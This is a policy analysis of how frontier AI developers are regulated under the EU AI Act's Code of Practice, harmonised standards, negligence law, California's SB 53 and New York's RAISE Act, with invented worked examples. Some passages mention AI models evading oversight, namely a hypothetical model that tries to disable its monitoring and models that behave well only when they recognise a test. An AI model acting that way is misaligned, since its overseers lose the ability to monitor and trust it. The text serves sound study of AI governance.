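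The Commission can also write the technical requirements itself, as common specifications. According to the European Commission's *Article 41* page, these create the same presumption, and a company that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. But this power is a fallback, available only if the Commission has first requested a standard and the standards organisations have refused, missed the deadline, departed from the request or dealt inadequately with fundamental rights. There must also be no listed standard and no prospect of one within a reasonable period. By early 2026 the Commission had not requested any standard for general-purpose models, so the first condition had not been met.

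### Does the Code create a presumption of conformity?

The AI Act's text suggests that a company is not presumed to comply with the Act just because it follows the Code of Practice, though some papers claim that it is. A 2026 amendment makes that claim hard to defend.

Under Article 55(2), developers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published", but the separate sentence granting a presumption of conformity mentions only harmonised standards. The Code also includes a disclaimer that adherence to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

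The amendment is the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that took effect in late July 2026. Its recital 41 states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Recitals are not binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles. This one explains why the legislators changed Article 56.

The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act (a binding decision on how to apply a law) and give it "general validity within the Union". The Act never defined general validity, but on the strongest reading, an approved code would have become the only accepted way to demonstrate compliance, even for companies that had refused to sign it. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, monitors how well it works and publishes its assessment.

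The law firm Osborne Clarke's comparison of the old and new texts, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved code of practice" although the legislators removed the approval procedure. Under a literal reading, no future code could qualify. Recital 41 supports a more sensible reading, under which developers may rely on any code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, as it did with the current Code in August 2025. The recital cites Article 54(2), which is about a foreign developer's representative in the EU, but this is almost certainly a mistake for Article 55(2).

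It is also unclear how far developers can rely on the Code once the first standard is published. If that standard covers only cybersecurity, the words "until a harmonised standard is published" could mean that developers lose the right to rely on the Code for all their other duties too. They would then have neither a code nor a standard for most of their duties, so a court would probably decide that they lose this right only for the duties the standard covers.

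So the Code does not create a presumption. Only harmonised standards and common specifications do. Since neither exists for general-purpose models, a developer currently has no document it can follow to obtain the presumption.

The Commission keeps one stronger power. Under Article 56(9), it may impose common rules if a code could not be finalised by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. The experts finished the Code on 10 July 2025, so the Commission would have to reverse its finding that the Code is adequate before it could use this power. The power probably had more influence during the drafting, when companies knew that the Commission could write the rules without them if the Code failed.

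### What a signature is worth

The Commission has announced that it will focus on whether companies that sign the Code keep their commitments, so signatories know what it will check. It can also count those commitments in a company's favour when it sets a fine.

A company that does not sign the Code has the same duties under Article 55, but must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance". In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission suggests that such a company could compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps, and warns that the company may receive more requests for information. The Commission also expects companies that do not sign the separate code on AI-generated content to demonstrate compliance by other means. In practice, the Code is a benchmark even for companies that reject it, because officials will want to know what an alternative plan leaves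 out.

The list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but no leading Chinese developer. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

The Omnibus has made Meta's refusal to sign the Code less risky for the company. The Commission can no longer give the Code general validity, so any dispute would be about whether Meta's own measures satisfy Article 55. The article is vague, which would make such a dispute difficult for both sides. Meta would have to show that its measures are adequate without an agreed standard, and the Commission would have to explain what was missing without treating the Code as law.

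xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. The Act expressly allows the reverse choice, since developers of models without systemic risk may limit themselves to the duties in Article 53. It does not mention xAI's choice, but the Commission accepted it. For risk management, xAI is in the same position as a company that signed the whole Code.

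### Standards that exist, and standards that do not

CEN and CENELEC have a joint committee on AI, but it has been working on standards for high-risk systems, such as exam scoring and medical devices. It missed its original deadline of April 2025. The European Union gives the late standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also orders the Commission to request further standards for companies that must follow both the high-risk rules and the product laws, but it contains no such order for general-purpose models.

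The duties for general-purpose models began on time in August 2025, although no standard existed, because the Code was ready three weeks earlier. This is a strong practical argument for codes. A code has less legal effect than a standard, but experts can write one in under a year. If a legislature waits for standards, a slow committee can delay the law.

International standards already exist for AI risk management. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a company's AI management system, and an auditor can certify a company against it. ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance on applying the general risk standard ISO 31000 to AI. Neither appears in the Official Journal as a harmonised standard for the AI Act, so following them creates no presumption of conformity. Their content also suits the Act poorly, because both start from an organisation's own objectives, although ISO/IEC 42001 does require an assessment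 of effects on people and society. A certificate shows that a company has policies, responsible staff and regular reviews, but not that a particular model is safe enough to release.

The risk-management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary, but legislators can give such documents legal weight by referring to them. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice into their safety frameworks. A developer must explain its choice of standards but need not adopt any particular one. A 2025 Texas law goes further by giving a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or a comparable framework.

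China gives voluntary standards force through registration. Companies that offer generative AI to the public may have to register their services, and officials use technical standards to judge the applications. Under a technical document from 2024, a company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draw at least 1,000 of them for a test. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The authorities later turned the document into a recommended national standard.

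An inspector can easily repeat such a test. But the questions are about unlawful and harmful content, and a model could answer all of them acceptably and still work around its operators' controls. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released in September 2025, lists loss of human control as a risk, but it has no direct legal force and matters mainly because standards committees and regulators draw on it. Until they write a test for loss of control, Chinese inspectors will have much the same difficulty as European ones.

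### Leaving the detail to the courts

A legislature can also rely on a general duty of reasonable care, as in negligence law, and let courts decide case by case what that duty required. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) discusses clarifying existing tort law, the law of civil wrongs that includes negligence, as an alternative to new duties for companies that modify other companies' models. A legislature could do the same for the original developers.

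American judges sometimes describe reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution and

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the size of the loss. If the precaution only reduces the probability, *P* is the size of the reduction. Suppose that better containment of a model would cost $5 million and would reduce the chance of a $20 billion accident by one in a thousand. The expected benefit is $20 million, so leaving the containment out would be negligent. If it reduces the chance by only one in ten thousand, the benefit is $2 million and the company may leave it out. Nobody can currently estimate the probability of loss of control well enough to say which of these cases applies.

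When the formula gives no clear answer, courts can look at what other companies do. A developer could show that it had followed the Code or ISO/IEC 42001, and the person suing could point to measures in those documents that the developer had skipped. Neither kind of evidence would settle the case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply such radios, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can take fewer precautions than prudence requires.

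A harmonised standard does not fully protect a company from private claims. In *James Elliott* (2016), an Irish builder sued a supplier of crushed stone after the stone swelled and cracked a building in Dublin. The EU's Court of Justice held that the Irish court, in deciding whether the stone was of proper quality under the law of sale, was not bound by the presumption attached to a European standard for such stone. An AI developer that follows a harmonised standard could therefore satisfy a regulator and still lose a private lawsuit.

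Negligence law needs no detailed rules written in advance, and courts can use it to condemn a practice that the whole industry shares. But a court usually rules after the harm, and compensation depends on proof that the developer caused it and on the developer having enough money to pay. Both conditions may fail in the worst accidents, so liability can supplement risk-management duties but can't adequately replace them.

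### Rules or principles

The table of invented requirements at the start of this section runs from a principle to specific rules. *From Principles to Rules*, by Schuett and colleagues, compares the two approaches. Specific rules give companies more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better when the regulator doesn't know which behaviour would achieve its aim. The paper recommends starting with principles under close supervision, urgently building up the regulator's expertise, and moving towards rules as knowledge improves.

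A similar trade-off arises in deciding who must comply. Williams and colleagues compare a test based on how much compute a developer uses to modify a model with one based on whether the developer has reason to believe its changes create an unacceptable risk. The second test is closer to what the legislator cares about and needs fewer updates, but it leaves companies less sure whether the law applies to them. They propose combining both kinds of test.

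The recommendation to start with principles relies on developers' expertise, as management-based regulation generally does. But a company that interprets a vague duty for itself will be tempted to choose a cheap interpretation. Only a well-informed regulator can object, so starting with principles amounts to self-regulation if supervision is weak.

Specific rules also allow dishonest compliance, because a company that knows the exact test can train a model to pass it without removing the underlying danger. A regulator can reduce this problem by fixing the procedure and keeping some test cases secret. For example, it could require every developer to record its acceptance criteria before testing and let an independent evaluator choose the tasks. Whether the safeguards are adequate would still be a matter of judgement, even though a rule sets the procedure.

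The law can be much more precise about some harms. The Omnibus bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. If a system is not intended for this, the ban applies when such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. "Reasonable" is still open to argument, and recital 12 ties the adequacy of safeguards to the state of the art, but an inspector can enter requests and see whether the images appear. No comparable test exists for loss of control, because a model's good behaviour in a thousand trials may be weak evidence of how it will behave with new tools or in a new setting.

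### Can private bodies write public law?

Critics of standards object that private bodies in effect decide what the law requires. Following a standard is voluntary, but the presumption of conformity makes it the safest way to comply, and proving that another method is just as good can be expensive. Technical committees write the standards, and elected politicians do not vote on them. Large companies can afford to send employees to these committees for years, while charities and universities often cannot.

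Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, apply this worry to systems that act with little supervision. They warn that the freedom the Act gives developers, together with industry's role in writing standards, could weaken the limits on such systems. No standard for general-purpose AI exists yet, so it is too early to tell whether this will happen, but companies that help write the standards they must meet have an incentive to make them easy to meet.

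The EU's Court of Justice has dealt with part of the objection. In *James Elliott* it held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law even though a private organisation wrote it, so the Court may interpret it. It reasoned that public authorities keep control, because the Commission requests the standard, supervises the work and lists the result. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Commission had refused to give two non-profit organisations access to four standards, mainly on toy safety, to protect commercial interests. The Court ruled for the organisations, reasoning that people have an overriding interest in being able to read standards that are part of the law.

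These judgments address the complaints about secrecy and judicial control better than the complaint about who writes the standards. A court can interpret a weak standard but cannot easily replace it with a strong one. The Commission can refuse to list a standard, but companies then have no presumption of conformity to rely on until somebody writes a better one. Defenders of the system reply that civil servants lack the knowledge to write detailed tests, and that companies remain free to comply in another way. They could add that a legal duty with no standard behind it delegates even more, because each developer then writes its own.

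The Code partly met the objection. Its text is free to read, independent experts led the drafting, nearly 1,000 people attended the opening session, and the drafters published three drafts for comment. But developers also had their own workshops, and outsiders cannot tell how much influence each group had. The idea of using codes came from a 2023 paper by the French, German and Italian governments, which proposed "mandatory self-regulation" as an alternative to untested legal norms. The EU institutions then added codes to the Act in negotiations that have no public record.

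The Omnibus has reduced both the legal force of the next code and public control over it. Under the earlier rules, the Commission would have had to put a code to a committee of member-state representatives to give it general validity. Now the Commission assesses a code on its own authority. It must take "utmost account" of the opinion of the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit, but the Board cannot block its decision.

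## What must a developer do under the European Code of Practice?

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments for developers of models with systemic risk. A developer that follows them writes one general plan, called the safety framework, and a separate Model Report for each model. It records nearly everything else it does under the commitments in these documents, and sends them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

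The commitments implement the four duties in Article 55(1) of the AI Act. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises these duties as evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and keeping the model secure. The Code cites Article 55(1) as a whole under every commitment, so the last column of this table is an interpretation. "Release" means placing the model on the EU market.

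| Step | Where the developer records it | Deadline | Who sees it | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a safety framework | Framework | Four weeks after notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before release | AI Office, within five business days of internal approval | Assess and mitigate |
| Identify risks and model how harm could happen | Model Report | Release | AI Office | Assess and mitigate |
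| Evaluate the model | Model Report | Release | AI Office | Evaluate |
| Decide whether the risk is acceptable | Criteria in the framework, reasons in the Model Report | As for each document | AI Office | Assess and mitigate |
| Add safety mitigations | Model Report | Release | AI Office | Assess and mitigate |
| Add security mitigations | Model Report | Release | AI Office | Keep secure |
| Name who is responsible | Framework | As for the framework | AI Office | Assess and mitigate |
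| Watch the model after release | Updated Model Report | At least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | AI Office, within five business days of internal approval | Evaluate, assess and mitigate |
| Report serious incidents | Incident reports | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Report incidents |

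### Writing the framework

Suppose a company is about to train the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier sections, which it calls Heron. The company, its decisions and its test results are invented. On 15 March it notifies the Commission that training will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. Its management must then approve a framework by 12 April, four weeks later. The other deadline, two weeks before release, falls later because the company plans to release Heron on 1 September.

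In its framework, the company must state when it will run quick tests during training, how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and which safeguards it will need at each risk level. It must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached so far. The forecast can be a range of dates, but the company must give its assumptions.

The Code calls these levels systemic risk tiers. A tier must be measurable and defined in terms of what a model can do, and at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The Code does not set the tiers itself. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research organisation that tests AI models, suggests two for cyber offence. A model reaches the first tier if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight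 hours, and the second if it can do the same with challenges that would take 40 hours. METR warns that the safeguards it suggests for these tiers may not be sufficient.

The company adopts both tiers and borrows some of METR's safeguards. At tier 1, it will check the identity of customers who want advanced cyber features, monitor for criminal use and train the model to refuse harmful requests. At tier 2, it will add background checks, real-time monitoring of all use and limits on how much a customer can do. It also adds its own rule that customers who have not passed the checks must never be able to get tier 1 performance from a tier 2 model.

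### Finding the risks and modelling the harm

The company has no choice about whether to assess cyber offence. Every developer must assess four risks, whatever it expects to find:

- helping someone to carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or causing an accident with such materials;
- loss of control;
- enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure;
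- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

The Code's fixed list of four risks changed what companies had to cover. Henry Papadatos found in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that no company's framework dealt comprehensively with all four when the Code appeared. For instance, Anthropic's left out manipulation and Meta's left out loss of control.

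The company must also search for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and decide which of them are systemic.

For each risk it has identified, the company writes scenarios. In one scenario for Heron, a ransomware gang without any elite hackers uses the model to find an unknown flaw in an electricity company's remote-access software, breaks in and shuts down several substations. Testers therefore need to find out whether Heron can find a flaw and then pursue an attack for days. A test of how well it writes fraudulent emails would not show this. In his talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), the founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, said that companies almost never publish such scenarios. Outsiders then find it hard to criticise a company's thresholds, because they don't know what the thresholds are based on.

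The company must also estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It puts the annual chance of an attack costing more than €1 billion at 1% to 5%. A competitor could describe the same risk as "moderate" and also comply, because the Code accepts qualitative scores. This makes it hard for the AI Office to compare companies.

### Testing Heron

During training, a developer runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance. METR's template suggests a test at each doubling of effective compute and another before more staff get access. In June, one of these tests puts Heron above tier 1.

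The developer must then fully evaluate the model before releasing it. The testers need relevant expertise and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They must use state-of-the-art methods, which the Code's glossary defines as going beyond best practice. They must also include open-ended tests that might reveal something unexpected, and try at least as hard as the attackers in the scenarios would, giving the model tools and further training if necessary. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too.

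The testers use a version of Heron that doesn't refuse requests and give it the tools that a hacker would use. It solves half of the challenges that would take an expert 25 hours, which is above tier 1 and below tier 2.

The company cannot use this figure directly, because the Code requires a safety margin. The margin has to allow for abilities that the tests failed to bring out, for improvements after the test and for safeguards that may fail. The Code does not say how large it should be or how to calculate it. The company assumes that Heron's true ability is 1.25 times the measured figure, and that better tools will multiply it by another 1.6 before the next assessment:

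25 hours × 1.25 × 1.6 = 50 hours

With the margin, the company has to treat Heron as a tier 2 model. If it had chosen factors of 1.1 and 1.3, the result would have been about 36 hours and Heron would have stayed in tier 1. The Code's only requirement for the size of the margin is that it be "appropriate", so an official who preferred the larger factors would have to explain why the smaller ones were not.

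### Holding the release

A signatory may proceed with the development, release or use of a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. In August, Heron has the safeguards for tier 1 but not for tier 2, so it decides that the cyber risk is unacceptable and postpones the release. It also restricts its own use of the unprotected version to a small vetted team on an isolated network.

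The Code lets developers choose their safety mitigations and gives examples, such as filtering the training data, blocking dangerous outputs and opening access in stages. The chosen mitigations must withstand attack, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The company introduces the checks and limits it had planned for tier 2, and sends cyber requests from customers it has not checked to a weaker model.

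These safeguards would not help if someone stole the weights and ran Heron without them. The company must therefore set a "Security Goal" in which it specifies the attackers it intends to stop. Under the Code, these must include insiders, as well as outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, good infrastructure and up to €1 million. The Code also lists specific measures, such as encrypting stored weights, which a developer may replace only with others that achieve the same objective.

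METR's template would require protection against sophisticated state attackers before anyone starts to develop a tier 2 model, but the company promises only the minimum. The AI Office could object to this, because the goal must also cover "other expected threat actors", and a state might well want a model as good at hacking as Heron.

The company then has to repeat the risk assessment. Testers spend four weeks trying to get dangerous help through an unchecked account. With their best method, they solve half of the challenges that would take an expert three hours. The company applies its factor of two and gets six hours, which meets its own rule because it is below the eight-hour limit of tier 1. It also finds the other risks acceptable and approves the release in October.

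Heron remains a tier 2 model because the safeguards limit what unchecked customers can get from it without changing what it can do. Google, which signed the Code, makes a similar distinction. Under the *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind assesses inherent risk before mitigation and residual risk after it, then decides whether to accept the residual risk.

Campos expects the rule against proceeding to end a practice he saw in Anthropic's policy at the time, which was to continue with short-term safeguards when the long-term ones were not ready. This seems optimistic, because the rule applies only when the company itself judges a risk unacceptable, and a company in a hurry could judge its short-term safeguards good enough.

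### Filing the Model Report

The company must give the AI Office access to its Model Report by the time Heron goes on sale. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, how large its safety margins are, and what would invalidate this reasoning. It contains all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can check whether the company's summary is fair. It must also specify how the company intends the model to behave and outline how it will develop the model over the next six months.

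The company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith. It must still immediately send its reasons for proceeding, but the test results could arrive three weeks after the first customers start using Heron. In either case, like the chicken plant, the company can start without approval under the Code but must be able to justify its plan afterwards.

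The public sees much less, because a company has to publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. In AI Frontiers, Papadatos describes publication as a requirement and counts it as progress, while CSET thinks the condition greatly reduces public scrutiny. The wording supports CSET's view, since a company can argue that the AI Office already has everything it needs to assess the risk.

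A developer can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. For example, the company can skip the outside evaluators, the six-monthly updates and the public summary for a smaller Heron it releases later, if that model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, creates no materially different risk scenario and has no other feature that would materially increase the risk. Campos explains that this lets a company put most of its effort into the largest model in a family.

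### Responsibility and monitoring

Responsibility for systemic risk has four parts, which the company assigns in its framework:

- The head of product manages the risks from Heron day to day.
- A chief risk officer supports and monitors this work, and may not also run research or product development.
- A committee of the board oversees the process.
- The internal audit team tells the board whether the process works.

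The Code presumes that such an arrangement is sufficient, but allows others. It gives none of these people a veto. If the head of product and the chief risk officer had disagreed about Heron, the company would have settled the matter under its own rules, and its Model Report would have had to describe how it reached the decision.

After release, the company must keep collecting evidence on whether the risk is still acceptable. The Code suggests sources such as user feedback, known malware and online forums. If Heron is among the company's most capable models, the company must send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months, unless Heron's abilities, tendencies and permissions are unchanged or a more capable model will replace it within a month.

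Some changes require the company to update the report early. In December the company wants to let customers run Heron for several days on a single task. This might raise the 25-hour result, so the company must complete a new assessment and update the report before it offers the feature.

The developer must also review the framework within 12 months of release, or earlier if something such as a near miss casts doubt on it. It must keep detailed documentation on the model for at least ten years after release.

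### Who decides what is acceptable?

Heron's release depended on the company's choice of the 40-hour tier, the factor of two and the rule about unchecked customers. The Code required the company to set and justify a measurable tier, a safety margin and a way of deciding, but left the specifics to the company. CSET warns that commercial interests could make companies less cautious when they have this much discretion.

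Papadatos makes a similar criticism and contrasts AI with aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires catastrophic failures to be rarer than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. He wants future rules for AI to set explicit limits too, but concedes that regulators would struggle to set them for every risk now.

The drafters have not answered this criticism directly. In their statement on the final text, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, they mention difficult trade-offs and legal constraints but not the acceptance criteria. They call the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world, but ask the Commission to review it regularly, for example every two years, and to keep issuing guidance in the meantime. The Code itself comes closest to a reply in a recital that describes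 the search for effective safety methods as an evolving challenge. On this view, fixed limits would be premature, and the Commission can tighten the requirements as knowledge improves.

Others have argued more fully for leaving the choice to companies. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes clear thresholds for extreme cyber risk as inherently difficult to set, because new flaws appear while others get fixed and because attackers and defenders use the same abilities. Campos praises the Code for setting goals and letting companies find the best way to meet them. He thinks a company would find it harder to exploit the wording of any single measure, because every detailed measure serves a general commitment to keep risk acceptable.

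His argument works only if someone outside the company can show that it has missed the goal, and the Code does not independently define "acceptable". A better defence is that thresholds are hard to set, but this mainly rules out a limit like aviation's, which depends on a failure rate that engineers can estimate. A regulator could instead set a capability tier for each of the four listed risks, much as METR did for cyber offence, and revise it every year. The tiers would be imperfect, but a company could not change them when it came under pressure.

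The Code currently lets a company change its tiers by updating its framework. CSET considers the duty to define tiers in advance an important safeguard, and Heron's company did have to choose its tiers before it knew the test results. But in August it could have raised tier 2 from 40 hours to 60, recorded its reasons in a changelog and sent the new version to the AI Office within five business days. Heron, at 50 hours with the margin, would then have been a tier 1 model and could have gone on sale in September. The AI Office would have seen the change and could have argued that the new framework was no longer state of the art. How firmly the tiers bind a company therefore depends on whether officials are willing to challenge such changes.

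According to the European Commission, the signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. The taskforce could lead companies to adopt similar risk tiers, though not necessarily strict ones.

### Fundamental rights and the list of four

None of the four listed risks is specifically a risk to fundamental rights. A developer must search for such risks, but it has to analyse one further only if it concludes that the risk is systemic, which requires the risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities. Suppose Heron writes weaker job references for people with foreign names. The company could observe that much smaller models do the same, conclude that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities, and stop there. It could not do this with cyber offence, because that risk is on the list.

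The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024) complained that the Code's first draft favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over documented harms to fundamental rights. It welcomed the draft's non-exhaustive list of risks, but expected companies to prioritise the listed risks. The final Code reinforces this priority by requiring measurable tiers for the four listed risks, while allowing developers to use other criteria for other risks that tiers do not suit.

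The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission's vice-president for technology, argues that the drafters made a legal error by confusing the test for which models the law covers with the risks their developers must manage. In its view, once a model's advanced capabilities bring it within the law, the developer should deal with its actual effects on society without having to show again that each risk is significant enough. The letter draws an analogy with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

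The drafters, by contrast, say in their statement that the core of the definition is that a risk must be specific to frontier capabilities, and they want the Commission to enforce the duties only for such risks. The wording of Article 3(65) supports them, since it ties the systemic risk itself, and not just the covered model, to high-impact capabilities. But the same sentence mentions fundamental rights alongside health and safety, so it gives no reason to leave rights out altogether. The drafters did not leave them out entirely, since their description of harmful manipulation includes exploitation based on protected characteristics.

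The drafters' approach matters more because other parts of the AI Act do not already deal with discrimination. The high-risk rules have been postponed, and even once they start, they would not necessarily cover a general chatbot that someone asks to write a job reference.

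## Is it enough to make developers publish a safety plan and keep to it?

Under the EU's Code of Practice, officials receive a developer's full safety framework, while the public may see only a summary. The American state laws require a large developer to post its framework on its website, and the developer breaks the law if it departs from the framework or misdescribes its compliance. But the developer writes the framework itself and needs no official's approval, so its legal duties depend largely on what it chooses to promise.

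### What California requires

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, according to the text of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters:

- national and international standards and industry best practice;
- the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities;
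- mitigations;
- the review of test results and mitigations before release or extensive internal use;
- assessment by third parties;
- updates to the framework;
- the security of unreleased weights;
- critical safety incidents;
- internal governance;
- risks from internal use, including a model getting around oversight.

The framework has to cover only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Because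 the harm must come from a single incident, a model that committed 10,000 unrelated thefts of $200,000 each would probably fall outside the definition, although the losses would total $2 billion.

The duty on standards is easy to satisfy because a company only has to describe its approach. One company could name the NIST framework, list the parts it applies and explain each departure, but another could comply by writing only that it follows developments in standards and takes them into account where appropriate. Similarly, a company must describe how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before release, but the statute does not require the mitigations to be adequate.

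A company must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a model.

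SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must keep the redacted information for five years.

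The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that publishes no transparency report breaks the law without risking this penalty.

### Employees who report a problem

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company follows its framework, so SB 53 protects some of the employees who can. The new protection covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager, and may not use a contract to stop them from reporting one. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

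Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send an employee who makes a report monthly updates on the investigation, and inform officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

These employees may also report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has followed its framework. This is useful when the framework commits the company to little. But the attorney general can seek a penalty only for a breach of the statute, and such a danger is not in itself a breach.

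### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act now has much the same design as California's SB 53. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that dropped the prohibition and replaced most of the text with language modelled on SB 53.

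From 1 January 2027, New York requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework, as California does. New York's maximum penalty for repeat violations is higher, at $3 million, and its deadline for reporting incidents is shorter. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the federal FRONTIER Act, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, groups the two laws with Illinois's SB 315 as "closely related" statutes.

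Neither California nor New York sets a minimum level of safety. California's legislators included a finding that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the finding is not enforceable.

### Two companies that comply

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each have more than $500 million in revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Both have published frameworks, but Alder's is strict and Birch's is vague.

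| Topic | Alder's framework | Birch's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than one attempt to disable monitoring in 500 trials | A significant ability to evade oversight |
| Mitigation | No internal use until new trials meet the limit | Safeguards proportionate to the risk |
| Decision | The chief risk officer must agree | Senior management considers all relevant evidence |
| Outside assessment | An independent evaluator repeats the trials for every new model | Outside experts take part where useful |
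| Standards | Applies NIST's framework and explains every departure | Takes account of standards where appropriate |

Each company runs 500 trials, and each model tries to disable its monitoring four times. Alder's published limit bars it from using its model internally after this result. If Alder does so anyway, the attorney general can compare the test log with the limit and sue. Birch's managers meet for an hour, decide that four attempts are not significant, and give the model to all their engineers without violating the company's framework.

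The attorney general could argue that Birch's framework does not really contain a threshold and is therefore not the "compliant document" that SB 53 requires. This argument would be strong if Birch had left thresholds out entirely, but it is weaker when Birch has addressed them vaguely, because the statute covers the thresholds "used by" the developer and doesn't require them to be measurable. The EU's Code does require measurable tiers for loss of control, so Birch's wording would not comply with it.

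The comparison also shows a perverse incentive. Alder risks a penalty only because it made a precise promise, so its lawyers have good reason to recommend Birch's wording. Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts this incentive when a law penalises only the failure to carry out a plan.

Alder could also change its promise. SB 53 gives a company 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and a justification for the change. Alder could raise its limit to five attempts on Monday, start using the model on Tuesday and tell the public four weeks later. In the meantime it could stay silent about the change, though it could not claim that the old limit still applied, because that would be misleading.

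Real frameworks have so far been more specific than Birch's. Every policy in METR's original 2024 study used capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). But companies wrote those policies voluntarily, before the state could penalize them for breaking a promise, so the policies are weak evidence of what companies will promise once it can.

### What publication can achieve

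The best argument for the American design is that outsiders can find faults in a plan they can read. Because Meta had published its framework, Henry Papadatos could point out in 2025 that it left out loss of control. SB 53 makes Birch publish its vaguely worded plan, so journalists, customers, investors and its own staff can compare it with Alder's. The legislature found that while publication was voluntary, not all developers had reported consistently or in enough detail.

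Developers can also improve a self-written plan quickly. If researchers discover that models behave well in tests because they recognise that they are being tested, Alder can change its testing method the same week without waiting for the legislature. Legislators can learn from the published plans which limits companies can work with.

These benefits depend on someone acting on the information. Birch's customers may care more about price and quality, and most of the people a catastrophe would harm are not its customers. Disclosure works best when the reader can punish the company, but under SB 53 the state cannot punish a company for a weak plan.

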